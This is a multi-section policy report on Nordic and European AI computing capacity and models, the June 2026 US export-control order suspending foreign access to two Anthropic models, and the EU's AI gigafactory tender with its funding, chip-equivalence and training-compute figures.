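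The schedule slipped as well. Fenstad's *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik* (2026) reported that the contractor Hent would build three buildings totalling 100 megawatts and finish in 2027. ServerNews' *Сдача ЦОД Nscale в норвежском Глом-фьорде отложена на полгода* reported that Nscale's smaller site at Glomfjord was running 6.4 of its planned 30 megawatts in the autumn of 2026. The same article put Nscale's signed contracts in all countries at $103 billion, much of it with Anthropic and Microsoft.

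Nscale is hard to assign to a country. Its headquarters are in London, it has a holding company in the Netherlands, and its largest shareholder is Aker. Nvidia, which supplies its chips, has also invested $683 million in it. Google and TikTok have their own data centres in Norway. Digi.no's *Dette burde vært sommerens store nyhet* puts the first phase of Google's in Skien at 240 megawatts and TikTok's in Hamar at 150.

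Norway gains construction work, tax revenue and experience from these projects. House prices in Narvik rose 14 percent in a year while Oslo's fell 2 percent. Residents worry about their electricity bills, because the finished centre will use eight times as much power as the whole municipality (both from Rzeczpospolita's *Norweskie miasto przeżywa gorączkę złota. Wszystko przez centrum AI*). The projects will not give Norwegian hospitals or ministries AI capacity to fall back on unless the government reserves some. In November 2026 Norway and the United Kingdom agreed to explore commercial hosting for "national compute assets and public workloads", according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*. Such hosting could become that reserve, but the statement commits neither government to buy anything.

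Power is also less plentiful than the prices imply. Nscale alone has applied for 1,800 megawatts, which Digi.no estimates would use almost 9 percent of Norway's electricity, and the grid operator will not approve every request. Stian Jenssen, who runs Nscale's Norwegian business, has argued that if Norway leaves the capacity unused, the value could end up in Sweden. A Hamar politician made the same argument about a rival Norwegian town to justify voting for TikTok's data centre. Officials have so far competed for these companies, but if they agreed on a common Nordic policy, they could ask for more in return, such as a share of the computing time for public use.

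### Models trained on Nordic text

AI Sweden, the national centre for applied AI, began the first large effort to train a language model for the region. With the state research institute RISE and a research programme financed by the Wallenberg family's foundation, it collected the Nordic Pile, about 1.2 terabytes of text in Swedish, Norwegian, Danish, Icelandic and English. In 2023 the partners published GPT-SW3, a family of models with up to 40 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. They trained the models on about 320 billion tokens, using Berzelius, an Nvidia computer in Linköping that the same foundation had donated. DeepSeek trained V3 on 46 times as many tokens the following year.

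GPT-SW3 did not cover Finnish, which is unrelated to the Scandinavian languages. Researchers at the University of Turku and the Helsinki company Silo AI trained a model that does, the 34-billion-parameter Poro, on 512 of LUMI's AMD processors. They wanted a trillion tokens but had only tens of billions in Finnish, so they repeated the Finnish text several times and used English and computer code for most of the training run. On FIN-bench, a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks in Finnish, Poro beat open American models of similar size, such as Meta's Llama 33B, and it was competitive with them in English. The same partners then trained the Viking models, with 7 to 33 billion parameters, on two trillion tokens that also covered Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic.

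AMD, the American company that supplied LUMI's chips, bought Silo AI for $665 million in August 2024. Silo AI had led Finland's model-building. Its engineers stayed in Finland and the model weights remained open, but the company was now American-owned.

The next models started from foreign ones. In 2025, AMD's Finnish team and the Turku researchers made Poro 2 by continuing to train Meta's Llama 3.1 on 165 billion tokens of Finnish, English, code and mathematics. Meta had trained the original on about 15 trillion tokens, so the additional training used roughly 1 percent as much text. Poro 2 was clearly better than Llama 3.1 in Finnish. AI Sweden did something similar with a smaller Llama model and Scandinavian text, and Norwegian researchers have built on Mistral's models. Building on open weights protects the Nordic teams against a sudden loss of access, but they still have to wait for a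 foreign company to publish the next good model.

EuroEval, formerly ScandEval, is the main public comparison of models in Nordic languages, covering tasks such as reading comprehension, grammar and general knowledge. By 2025 the leading American commercial models topped its rankings for Swedish, Danish and Norwegian, and open-weight models from Meta, Google and China's Alibaba also outscored GPT-SW3 and Viking. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the Nordic models, which are older and smaller and had less training in following instructions. Several of the tests are also translated from American ones, so they are a poor measure of what a model knows about Swedish law or Danish schools. Still, general models have improved greatly, and quality in everyday Swedish is no longer a strong reason for a government to train its own model from scratch.

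In 2023, Iceland instead worked with OpenAI to improve GPT-4's Icelandic, using volunteers to grade the model's answers. This was cheap and sensible for a language with so few speakers, but it gave Iceland no control over the model. A Nordic model makes more sense where officials need to know what text it was trained on or must run it on a closed network.

### Joint bodies with small budgets

New Nordics AI is the main common institution. It opened in Helsinki on 22 October 2025 as a partnership of five national AI organisations, from Denmark, Finland, Iceland, Norway and Sweden, according to Nordic Innovation's *New Nordic-Baltic AI center launched*. Its job is to spread the use of AI and advise on policy. The Nordic Council of Ministers, through which the five governments cooperate, gave it DKK 30 million (about €4 million) for 2025 to 2027, according to Werner (2025), *Nordic Council of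 Ministers Approves €4 Million for Nordic-Baltic AI Center*. Norway is paying five times that amount for its part of LUMI-AI.

A week after the opening, the Nordic culture ministers agreed to fund a network for language models, which became one of the centre's first tasks. The Nordic Council of Ministers' *Nordic ministers for culture invest in joint network for AI language models* (2025) describes the aim as models that reflect the region's languages and cultures. A network can share data and tests so that each country would not have to repeat the work, but €4 million would not train a large model even if the centre spent all of it on computing.

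On 6 November 2026 a forum of officials, executives and researchers convened by the centre presented 17 recommendations in Copenhagen. New Nordics AI's *Pohjoismaiden ja Baltian maiden yhteinen tekoälyfoorumi esittelee suosituksia tekoäly-yhteistyön tiivistämiseksi* (2026) highlights coordinated planning of energy and digital infrastructure, fewer critical dependencies and a common Nordic-Baltic AI market with clearer rules. The market would need the EU's support as much as that of the Nordic and Baltic governments, since the EU writes most of the rules that apply. The governments can coordinate energy planning themselves, and doing so would directly address the rivalry over data centres.

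Ministers meeting there the same day said that the region relied too heavily on a few digital suppliers and pointed to closer cooperation on buying cloud connectivity, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). If joint purchasing came to include cloud services, it could matter more than another declaration, because eight governments buying together could give a local cloud company the customers that, according to the Aalto researchers, it struggles to find in one small country.

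### A bloc or parallel programmes

The Nordic countries do not fund AI as a bloc. Their largest shared machine belongs to EuroHPC, and half of the machine's partner countries are outside the Nordic region. Sweden has its own AI factory, Denmark has a computer funded by a foundation, and Norway rents out land and power. Nordic model developers have also turned to European projects. Universities and companies from Finland, Sweden and Norway joined OpenEuroLLM, an EU-backed project with a budget of €37.4 million that set out in 2025 to train open models for all the EU's languages.

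The Nordic countries also differ in their foreign alignments. Pax Silica is a US-led group of states that cooperate on the supply chains for chips, minerals and AI. Sweden signed its declaration on 17 March 2026 to strengthen its competitiveness and technical expertise, according to Government of Sweden's *Sweden joins Pax Silica initiative* (2026). Finland had also joined by the time Norway signed in May, according to Government of Norway's *Norway Joins the Pax Silica Initiative*. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) listed those three and the EU as members in June, but not Denmark or Iceland. Membership is compatible with the November statement on dependence, because a country can secure American chips while looking for other suppliers. However, the uneven membership means the region has no common position towards Washington beyond the EU's.

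The closest thing to a regional computing plan came from companies. On 16 November 2026, Nokia, Nscale, the Swedish operator Telia, the Finnish cloud company Verda and the Estonian energy storage maker Skeleton announced a joint bid for an EU AI gigafactory. Nokia's *European technology leaders form AI Gigafactory Northern consortium* (2026) lists sites in Oulu in Finland, Iru in Estonia and Valmiera in Latvia, with a Swedish site still to be chosen. Splitting the computers across borders would let the partners use spare power wherever it was available, and one failed grid connection would not stop the whole project. But it would make training a single very large model harder, because that works best when the chips are close together. The plan has no site in Norway or Denmark, and the consortium still has to win the EU tender.

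## June 2026: the United States cuts off foreign users of two leading models

In November 2026 the Nordic ministers warned about relying on a few digital suppliers. Events in June had given a clear example of the risk. On 12 June the US government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two newest models. Anthropic had no quick way to tell foreigners from Americans, so it switched both models off for everyone. Selected American organisations could use one of them again from 26 June, and the other returned worldwide on 1 July.

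### Foreign governments ask for Mythos

Governments had begun competing for access two months before the order. In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Fearing that hackers would misuse it, the company gave it only to selected organisations, which could use it to find and fix flaws in their own products. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) named Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco among the members of the programme, Project Glasswing. Anthropic counted roughly 50 initial partners. According to Info.sk's *Anthropic ponúkol EÚ prístup k svojmu obávanému AI modelu Mythos* (2026), the only one outside the United States was the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government.

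The Next Web (2026) reported that Mythos had found flaws in systems that European banks and governments used every day, but that no European institution could see the findings. Euro-area finance ministers, the ECB and several EU member states demanded access. OpenAI offered the Commission its own new model, while Anthropic declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, then said that the Commission would obtain access "if needed" once its enforcement powers under the AI Act began in August (IAPP). The threat was probably weaker than it sounded, because the Act's rules for general-purpose models apply only to developers that offer their models in the EU.

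Commission officials planned to visit San Francisco in late May, and on 1 June the Commission confirmed that Anthropic had offered ENISA access. The two sides still had to settle the terms, including what access to EU systems Anthropic would get in return.

Canada and Japan moved faster. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, met Anthropic in April and called the limited release of its Mythos model "the responsible path", Global News reported. On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the release, and Canada's national cybersecurity centre gained access, according to BetaKit's *Canadian government gains access to Anthropic's powerful Mythos model*. The Japanese government and some Japanese financial institutions had access by 5 June (Asia News Network's *Japan given access to Anthropic's Mythos to boost cyber defence* (2026)).

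### The order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released two products built on one new model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to Glasswing partners. On 12 June the company received a letter from US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The government feared that foreign military or intelligence agencies could use the models for cyberattacks. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that other companies' models already offered the abilities in question.

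The letter required a licence before any foreign national could use either model anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Although the order allowed Anthropic to keep serving Americans, the company suspended both models for all users within hours. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that an email address and a payment card do not prove a user's citizenship.

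### What users lost and what they used instead

Fable's customers lost a model that had been on sale for three days. Anthropic's older models stayed available, including Claude Opus 4.8, the simplest replacement. Switching still took work, as some companies had set their software to adopt Anthropic's newest model automatically and could have been using Fable without having chosen it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised clients in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) to find every program that called the two models and to check, before switching, whether a substitute met their own rules on testing and data.

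Customers also carried most of the financial risk. According to Solicitors Journal (2026), AI suppliers' standard contracts often treat a government order as an event beyond the supplier's control, so the supplier can stop providing the service but the customer usually still has to pay. Large customers can negotiate better terms.

*Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that two American companies, Dragos and Cisco, kept the older Preview version of Mythos, while ENISA was cut off. Sources differ on whether ENISA already had access. PYMNTS's *EU and White House Met on Anthropic Access Following Ban* (2026) reported that the agency gained it at the start of June. But Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) describes only an offer in late May, followed by months of negotiation that the US order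 complicated. Bloomberg's account fits what the Commission said on 1 June, so ENISA probably lost a promised place in the programme rather than a tool it was already using.

### Access returns, to American organisations first

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which allowed a list of "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again, but Fable 5 remained unavailable. The list included more than 100 companies and institutions, according to Reuters' *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026), and Anthropic described them as US organisations. The exemption also covered foreign employees of these organisations and of Anthropic. A French engineer at an American company on the list could therefore use Mythos 5 again, but a French government agency could not.

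Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day with an additional safety filter that blocked harmless coding requests more often than before. Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over Mythos access for its remaining American and foreign partners.

In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to cooperate with the government on procedures for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick wrote that the department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

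### How an export control can apply to an online service

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence before sensitive goods, software or technical information go to foreigners. Commerce usually does this through published lists, but it can also tell one company privately that certain exports now need a licence. Lawyers call this an "is-informed" letter, and it takes effect without public consultation. Commerce had often used these letters to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that they did not have to approve these letters (S&P Global (2026)).

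The Commerce Department cited two legal grounds. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other concerns exports that might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The controls applied to every foreigner regardless of country, so Danes and Canadians needed the same licence as Russians. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another law firm's analysis, finds no precedent for using these grounds so broadly.

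The order covered foreign staff inside the United States through a rule on "deemed exports". Under this rule, a company that gives controlled technology to a foreign national on American soil is treated as exporting it to that person's home country. Permanent residents are exempt. Anthropic researchers on temporary visas were therefore barred from models they might have helped to build. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that such a rule could exclude some of the people needed to fix the safeguards.

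It is doubtful that using a model online counts as an export. A user sends a question and gets an answer, while the model's trained parameters stay on the developer's servers. Commerce had issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that existing law did not cover it.

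Commerce has two possible replies. Rozenshtein suggests that some of a model's answers could be controlled technical information if they would help someone build a cyberweapon. A competitor could also collect enough answers to train its own model, a practice known as distillation, so access would in time amount to handing over the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the distillation argument weak, because American companies are already allowed to share the machine-readable form of a program with foreign staff in the United States, even though an expert could laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later but did not give up its claim to the power to impose them.

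The order still worked immediately, because Anthropic is an American company and every request to its models passes through computers it can switch off. A developer cannot switch off an open-weight model that users have already downloaded. Open-weight models have so far escaped export controls because nobody can contain their distribution after publication, according to Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. Washington could perhaps stop an American developer from publishing its next model, and it could restrict exports of the chips that large models run on.

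### The encryption controls of the 1990s

The United States had tried before to keep powerful software from foreigners. Until 1996 it classed strong encryption as a munition. After copies of the email-encryption program PGP spread abroad, prosecutors investigated its author, Phil Zimmermann, for three years and then dropped the case. American companies sold foreigners deliberately weakened products, and in 1995 a French student broke a message protected by one of them in eight days. PGP's supporters printed its source code as a book, which they could legally export, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages to rebuild the program. The government relaxed most of the controls in 2000.

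Solicitors Journal attributes the failure of the encryption controls to the free availability of encryption around the world, which left American companies at a disadvantage with no real gain in security. It notes that AI is different because developers of the most advanced models usually provide them as a service rather than handing over copies, and because running such a model usually takes a data centre, whereas PGP ran on a home computer. The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that called the order a bad idea, argues that export controls work only where there are physical choke points. Anthropic's servers turned out to be one, since both models disappeared worldwide in an evening. The government had difficulty, however, separating the users it wanted to exclude from everyone else.

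In the long run the encryption precedent may fit better, because open models often catch up with closed ones after several months. Anthropic also reported that Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model not covered by the order, could already do the work that had prompted the order. But Anthropic considers Mythos 5 better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws, and until an open model catches up, access controls can still keep that ability from most foreigners.

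### Reactions in Brussels, at the G7 and in Canada

Regnier said that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners" and called the episode another reason for Europe to strengthen its technological sovereignty, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president, raised the ban with the Trump administration and spoke to Anthropic. On 7 July the Commission published an action plan on cybersecurity and AI. *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty* (Sevenard and Cook, 2026) quotes the plan's warning that without its own computing power, models and data, Europe would remain a user of systems that "others can suddenly switch off". The order strengthened an existing policy, as the Commission had proposed its Cloud and AI Development Act, which favours European cloud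 suppliers, earlier in June.

The leaders of the G7, a group of large industrial democracies, were meeting in Évian, France, that week. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, joined them and the heads of other AI companies for a working meal on 17 June. The order covered citizens of the six G7 members other than the United States (Canada, Japan, Britain, France, Germany and Italy), all of which are American allies.

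In Canada, Cohere's co-founder Aidan Gomez called the decision a "massive wake-up call" (Rieger (2026), in *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models*). Cohere sells an alternative to American models, so he had a commercial interest in raising the alarm. Rieger reports that others in Canada concluded from the ban that middle powers need guaranteed access to foreign frontier models and that relying on American technology is risky.

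European researchers disagreed about the remedy. Konrad Rieck of the Technical University of Berlin wanted Europe to develop and run its own capable models. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich called for Airbus-style joint investment, an idea close to the shared laboratory that others proposed in 2026. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute did not believe Europe could compete with Mythos. He preferred contracts that tie access to investment in data centres, backed by credible trade threats. A contract with Anthropic would not have kept Fable running in June, because the company had to obey the order regardless of its promises to customers. Röttger's plan therefore depends mainly on the trade threats, or on a commitment from the US government. Rieck's plan is also difficult, because Europe lacks the large data centres and electricity to train such models, as Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute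 Tübingen pointed out.

### How much the interruption mattered

By itself, the order did little lasting damage in the 18 days before its withdrawal. Few organisations could have come to depend on Fable 5 in three days, and older models could do most of the same work. American customers also lost access, which gave Washington a strong reason to settle. Rozenshtein noted that a long ban could shake confidence in the American AI industry.

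The effects were mild this time, but a more serious dispute could do more harm. Customers coped by moving to Opus 4.8, another model from the same American company, but Commerce could have sent the same kind of letter about that model. An order against all of a supplier's models, or against several suppliers during a trade conflict, would leave foreign users with only what they could run themselves or buy elsewhere. The affected governments got no warning or chance to object. The episode is a good argument for keeping a tested second supplier and a downloaded model in reserve, which costs much less than building a frontier model. It is a weaker argument for building one, since a European model that lagged far behind Mythos would not have helped ENISA find the same flaws.

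ENISA was still waiting for Mythos 5 after the controls ended. The agency received the model only in September, more than three months after the first offer. The wait matters for a cybersecurity agency because attackers may find the same flaws first. The Commission said that ENISA would not get the newer Mythos 5.1. Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the first foreign testers of the original model, did not get the new version either, according to Bloomberg. It is unclear whether Anthropic or the US government decided to withhold it.

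The nearest parallel came on 26 June, while the controls were still in force, when OpenAI postponed the public launch of its new GPT-5.6 and limited the model to a small group of vetted partners. It did so at the government's request rather than under a licence requirement, and the limit held back American customers as well as foreigners. OpenAI said that such a process should not become "the long-term default" (Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). An executive order of 2 June had already set up a voluntary arrangement under which developers can show the government new models up to 30 days before release. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow it.

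No second export-control order against an AI model had become public by early December 2026. Is-informed letters are confidential, so Commerce could have sent others that restricted a narrower group of users, but a developer could hardly have hidden another worldwide shutdown.

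## Europe, June to December 2026: AI gigafactories and a preference for European suppliers

When the United States cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, the European Commission was already working on two measures to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers. It wanted private consortia to build AI gigafactories and promised that the EU and its member states would be paying customers. It had also just proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act, which would favour suppliers under European control when governments buy cloud services. Six months later, nobody had won a gigafactory contract, and the Act was still a proposal.

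### How big a gigafactory has to be

The Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) defines a gigafactory by its purpose, as a facility able to handle very large models from development to mass use. It does not include the figure of about 100,000 advanced chips per site that the Commission gave in 2025 and newspapers have used since. In the preamble, ministers expected the next generation of frontier models to need at least three to four times as many top processors as Europe's best AI factories have. They judged that those AI factories could develop "mainly middle-range AI models".

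The numbers come from EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026), the rules for bidders that accompanied the call on 30 July. EuroHPC compares sites with JUPITER, a supercomputer in Jülich, Germany, whose capacity it puts at about 24,000 "H100 equivalents" (the H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022). It set the minimum at 75,000 for a medium-sized site and 100,000 for a large one, slightly more than three and four times JUPITER's capacity.

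EuroHPC measures capacity in H100 equivalents, so a bidder can meet the requirement with far fewer chips if they are newer. It counts Nvidia's GB300 as 4.55 H100s and its successor, Vera Rubin, as 7.26. A large site needs the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, which is about 22,000 GB300 chips or 13,800 Vera Rubin chips.

The scores somewhat favor new chips. EuroHPC measures how fast a processor calculates with numbers of different lengths, from 32 bits down to 4, and adjusts for the speed of its memory. It then takes a weighted average, with 60 percent of the weight on the 8-bit and 4-bit formats. Developers use these short formats mainly to run finished models. Training still depends heavily on 16-bit numbers, which a GB300 processes only about 2.5 times as fast as an H100.

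Bidders can compete in either of two lots, and each project has two phases:

| | Lot 1 (medium) | Lot 2 (large) |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | Up to 4 | Up to 3 |
| Phase 1 minimum, in H100 equivalents | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Phase 2 minimum, in H100 equivalents | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money per project, phase 1 | Up to €100 million | Up to €200 million |
| EU money per project, phase 2 | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |
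| Power for computing equipment, phase 2 | 120 megawatts | 150 megawatts |

The power requirement allows for a much bigger machine than the chip requirement. A rack of 72 GB300 chips draws roughly 140 kilowatts, so 22,000 chips need about 43 megawatts, and 150 megawatts could run some 77,000. EuroHPC lets bidders justify a lower power figure. It also gives larger machines a modest advantage. Doubling a Lot 2 site from 100,000 to 200,000 equivalents in phase 2 adds 5 points to a final score out of 100, and further increases add nothing.

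### Who may bid

Each consortium must appoint a company controlled by European companies or citizens as coordinator, to lead the project. The site must be in an EU country, which excludes Norway, and that country must have promised EuroHPC in writing to pay its share. Eighteen member states had signed the joint purchasing agreement by the summer, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, an EU website. The Netherlands, Belgium and Austria were among the nine that had not.

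The other partners can include companies from OECD countries, which are mostly rich economies, and from countries that have certain agreements with the EU, including through Pax Silica. EuroHPC's list of eligible countries includes the United States, Canada and four BRICS members (Brazil, Egypt, India and the UAE), but not China or Russia.

In March the European AI Forum, which represents more than 3,000 European AI companies, had asked for stricter rules. Its letter, *Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process* (2026), called on EuroHPC to exclude consortia dominated by non-European cloud companies. EuroHPC only partly met this request. It requires qualified staff of the coordinator or the host to run the core systems from inside the EU, and it bars the consortium from subcontracting core technical operations or data processing to companies established outside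 the EU.

But a hyperscaler can still join a consortium or rent a large block of chips as an "anchor customer". The sovereignty conditions do not cover the services it sells from that block, although the site's operator must still screen the end users. A gigafactory could therefore meet EuroHPC's conditions while much of its capacity served customers of Amazon or Microsoft.

### The EU as a customer

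The regulation let the EU pay in two ways. It could cover up to 17 percent of the cost of the computing equipment, in which case EuroHPC would own a matching part of the machine for at least five years. Or it could promise in advance to buy computing time worth up to the same amount. Either way, member states must at least match the EU's payment, which brings the expected public contribution to about a third of the equipment cost.

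EuroHPC chose the guaranteed purchase over direct funding, which would have made taxpayers share the construction cost and the risk. The consortium raises all the money for construction, and the public authorities pay nothing until the site has passed a technical audit and opened. They then pay a pre-agreed price for five years. The arrangement still helps with financing, because a bank will lend more readily to a company with a five-year government contract, but the private partners bear the loss if the project fails halfway.

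The EU and the states are buying managed services, such as software for training models and ready-made models for public offices, rather than bare chips. Under the regulation, public bodies, EU-funded researchers and small companies developing new products use the EU's share for free. EuroHPC may also hold competitions to give free computing time to projects that build open frontier models. These projects might need most of a site at once. EuroHPC asks operators to provide the public computing time in a single block for the heaviest jobs, but only on "a best-efforts basis".

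### Adding up the money

The EU's maximum contribution follows from the two lots:

Phase 1: (4 × €100 million) + (3 × €200 million) = €1 billion

Phase 2: (4 × €400 million) + (3 × €800 million) = €4 billion

Member states match the €5 billion, which brings the total to €10 billion, and the Commission expects at least €20 billion more from private investors. According to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026), only the EU's €1 billion for phase 1 is firm so far, because the EU budget for 2028 to 2034 still needs the approval of all 27 governments.

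Investors have to finance the construction of the gigafactories themselves, because the €10 billion in public money included in the €30 billion total pays for services after a site opens. They then earn part of their money back from the EU and the states.

Because of the 17 percent ceiling, a Lot 2 consortium must spend about €5.9 billion on computing equipment to receive the full €1 billion from the EU. Analysts estimated in 2025 that a rack of 72 GB300 chips would cost about $4 million. At that price, the 306 racks that meet the Lot 2 minimum cost about $1.2 billion, and 17 percent of that is about $210 million, less than a fifth of the maximum. Storage and networking would raise that amount a little. To receive the full €1 billion, a consortium would have to install close to the 100,000 physical chips reported in newspapers.

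*Sliby vs. realita*, an article on the Czech news site Lupa.cz, complains that the Commission first wanted to invest €20 billion and has ended up with €10 billion. The comparison is unfair because the €20 billion figure, from 2025, had no fixed public share and also counted on private investors. By the Commission's totals, the plan has grown from €20 billion for four sites to €30 billion for seven, which lowers the average per site from €5 billion to about €4.3 billion. EuroHPC JU estimates that a gigafactory will cost at least €4 billion to €5 billion.

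### What one site could train

A rough estimate of a site's training capacity multiplies the number of chips by their speed, by the proportion of that speed that a real training run achieves, and by time. For 100,000 H100s, at about 10^15 operations a second each, 35 percent utilisation and 90 days (7.8 million seconds), the result is:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.35 × (7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 2.7 × 10^26 operations

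Newer chips change the result, depending on how many the consortium installs and whether the estimate uses EuroHPC's scores or 16-bit speed:

| Site | By EuroHPC's scores | By 16-bit speed |
|---|---|---|
| 22,000 GB300 chips (Lot 2 minimum) | 2.7 × 10^26 | 1.5 × 10^26 |
| 77,000 GB300 chips (about 150 megawatts) | 9.5 × 10^26 | 5.2 × 10^26 |
| 100,000 GB300 chips (the newspapers' figure) | 1.2 × 10^27 | 6.8 × 10^26 |

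Even the smallest of these runs uses 15 times the compute of the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. The 100,000 H100s could repeat the final training run of DeepSeek V3 in a little over a day.

A minimum-size gigafactory would not match the leaders. The research group Epoch AI estimated that training xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. A minimum-size site would have to run without interruption for five to ten months to do as many. Epoch also found that the largest training runs had been growing four- or fivefold a year. At fourfold growth, they would reach about 8 × 10^27 operations by mid-2027, before any gigafactory opens. Developers now publish so little about their training that outsiders cannot check whether the growth has continued. Stargate's Texas campus, which OpenAI and its partners planned at about 1.2 gigawatts, would have eight times the power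 of a Lot 2 site.

A public project would get only part of a gigafactory's computing capacity. If the EU and the states together received a third of a minimum-size site, they could run between 5 × 10^25 and 9 × 10^25 operations in 90 days. That is enough to train a strong open model in many European languages, and several times what Epoch estimates GPT-4 took in 2022. Gigafactories can support capable European models, but the tender does not require enough capacity for a frontier model in 2028.

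### No bids in October, and three postponements

EuroHPC first set a deadline of 12 November for all bids. On 22 October it moved the deadline to 3 December, after receiving none, according to sources quoted in Infobae's *Bruselas aplaza al 3 de diciembre la convocatoria para las gigafactorías* (2026). Two weeks later it postponed Lot 1 again, to 4 February 2027, so that governments could finish their national budgets and commit their share. In the same announcement, published on the page *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (EuroHPC JU, 2026), it cancelled everything in the submission system for both lots and asked bidders to file again. At the end of November it extended the Lot 2 deadline to 30 December, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*.

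The absence of bids in October is weak evidence of low interest, since a consortium gains nothing by filing three weeks early and there had been 77 informal proposals before the tender. The postponements are more worrying because they suggest that some governments signed up before they had the money.

The Spanish bid is the best documented. The state technology company SETT would own 47.99 percent of the consortium and the Catalan government 1 percent. Telefónica, the construction group ACS and Banco Santander would have 15.67 percent each, and the software company Multiverse Computing 4 percent. Swissinfo's *La Comisión Europea abre la convocatoria para crear hasta siete gigafactorías* reports that Madrid planned to invest €720 million in the project and to contribute another €300 million through EuroHPC. EuroHPC wants governments to act mainly as customers, but the Spanish and Catalan governments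 would also own almost half of the supplier. In September, Economía Digital's *La candidatura española para la gigafactoría europea de IA* (2026) described the bid as far from meeting the EU's deadlines.

A Catalan official said there was "no plan B" for losing the tender, but the regional government believed the project, worth up to €5 billion, could be viable even if it lost, according to El Periódico Extremadura's *La Unión Europea abre la convocatoria de 10.000 millones de euros* (2026). If so, the EU may be paying for a site that investors would have built anyway.

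In Czechia, the broadcasting and data-centre company České Radiokomunikace wants to expand a site it is building near Prague. Jan Kavalírek, who works on the Czech project, told Lupa.cz that another unexpected delay did not look very professional. The Nordic-Baltic consortium led by Nokia announced its plans only in mid-November. Under EuroHPC's rules, at least one of the consortium's four sites must reach 75,000 H100 equivalents, and the EU would divide its funding among the countries by the number of chips in each.

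The Commission still expects to choose the winners in early 2027, although Lot 1 bids can arrive until February. Construction would begin that year, and each winner must open its site within 18 months of signing. If contracts are signed in mid-2027, the computers would be in service by the end of 2028. The sites would reach full size within a year of the EU releasing the money for phase 2.

### Chips, electricity and customers

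Critics' first objection to the gigafactories is that they would run on American hardware. Every processor in EuroHPC's table of performance scores comes from Nvidia, AMD or Google. In an August 2025 trade statement with the United States, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips. The Commission has since signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure supplies for the consortia, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost*.

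Depending on imported chips is less dangerous than depending on an online service such as Fable 5. Washington could cut off new deliveries, spare parts or software support for a gigafactory, but the installed chips would keep working, probably for years. The buyer would have time to look for alternatives, though China is currently the only other large supplier.

EuroHPC hopes the consortia will gradually replace foreign technology. It expects each site to have cloud and AI software under European control within four years of opening, and encourages the use of European chips in phase 2. ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories* reports the hope that large, predictable orders will persuade European companies to design AI processors.

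The scoring gives bidders little reason to risk using European chips. European added value, which includes technological sovereignty, is worth at most 6 of the 100 points in the final score, while price per unit of performance is worth 25. Bids can also earn some points under other headings for European software, data protection and secure supplies, and a bid that does badly on added value fails outright. Even so, a consortium that chose a slower European chip would probably lose more points on price than it gained on sovereignty.

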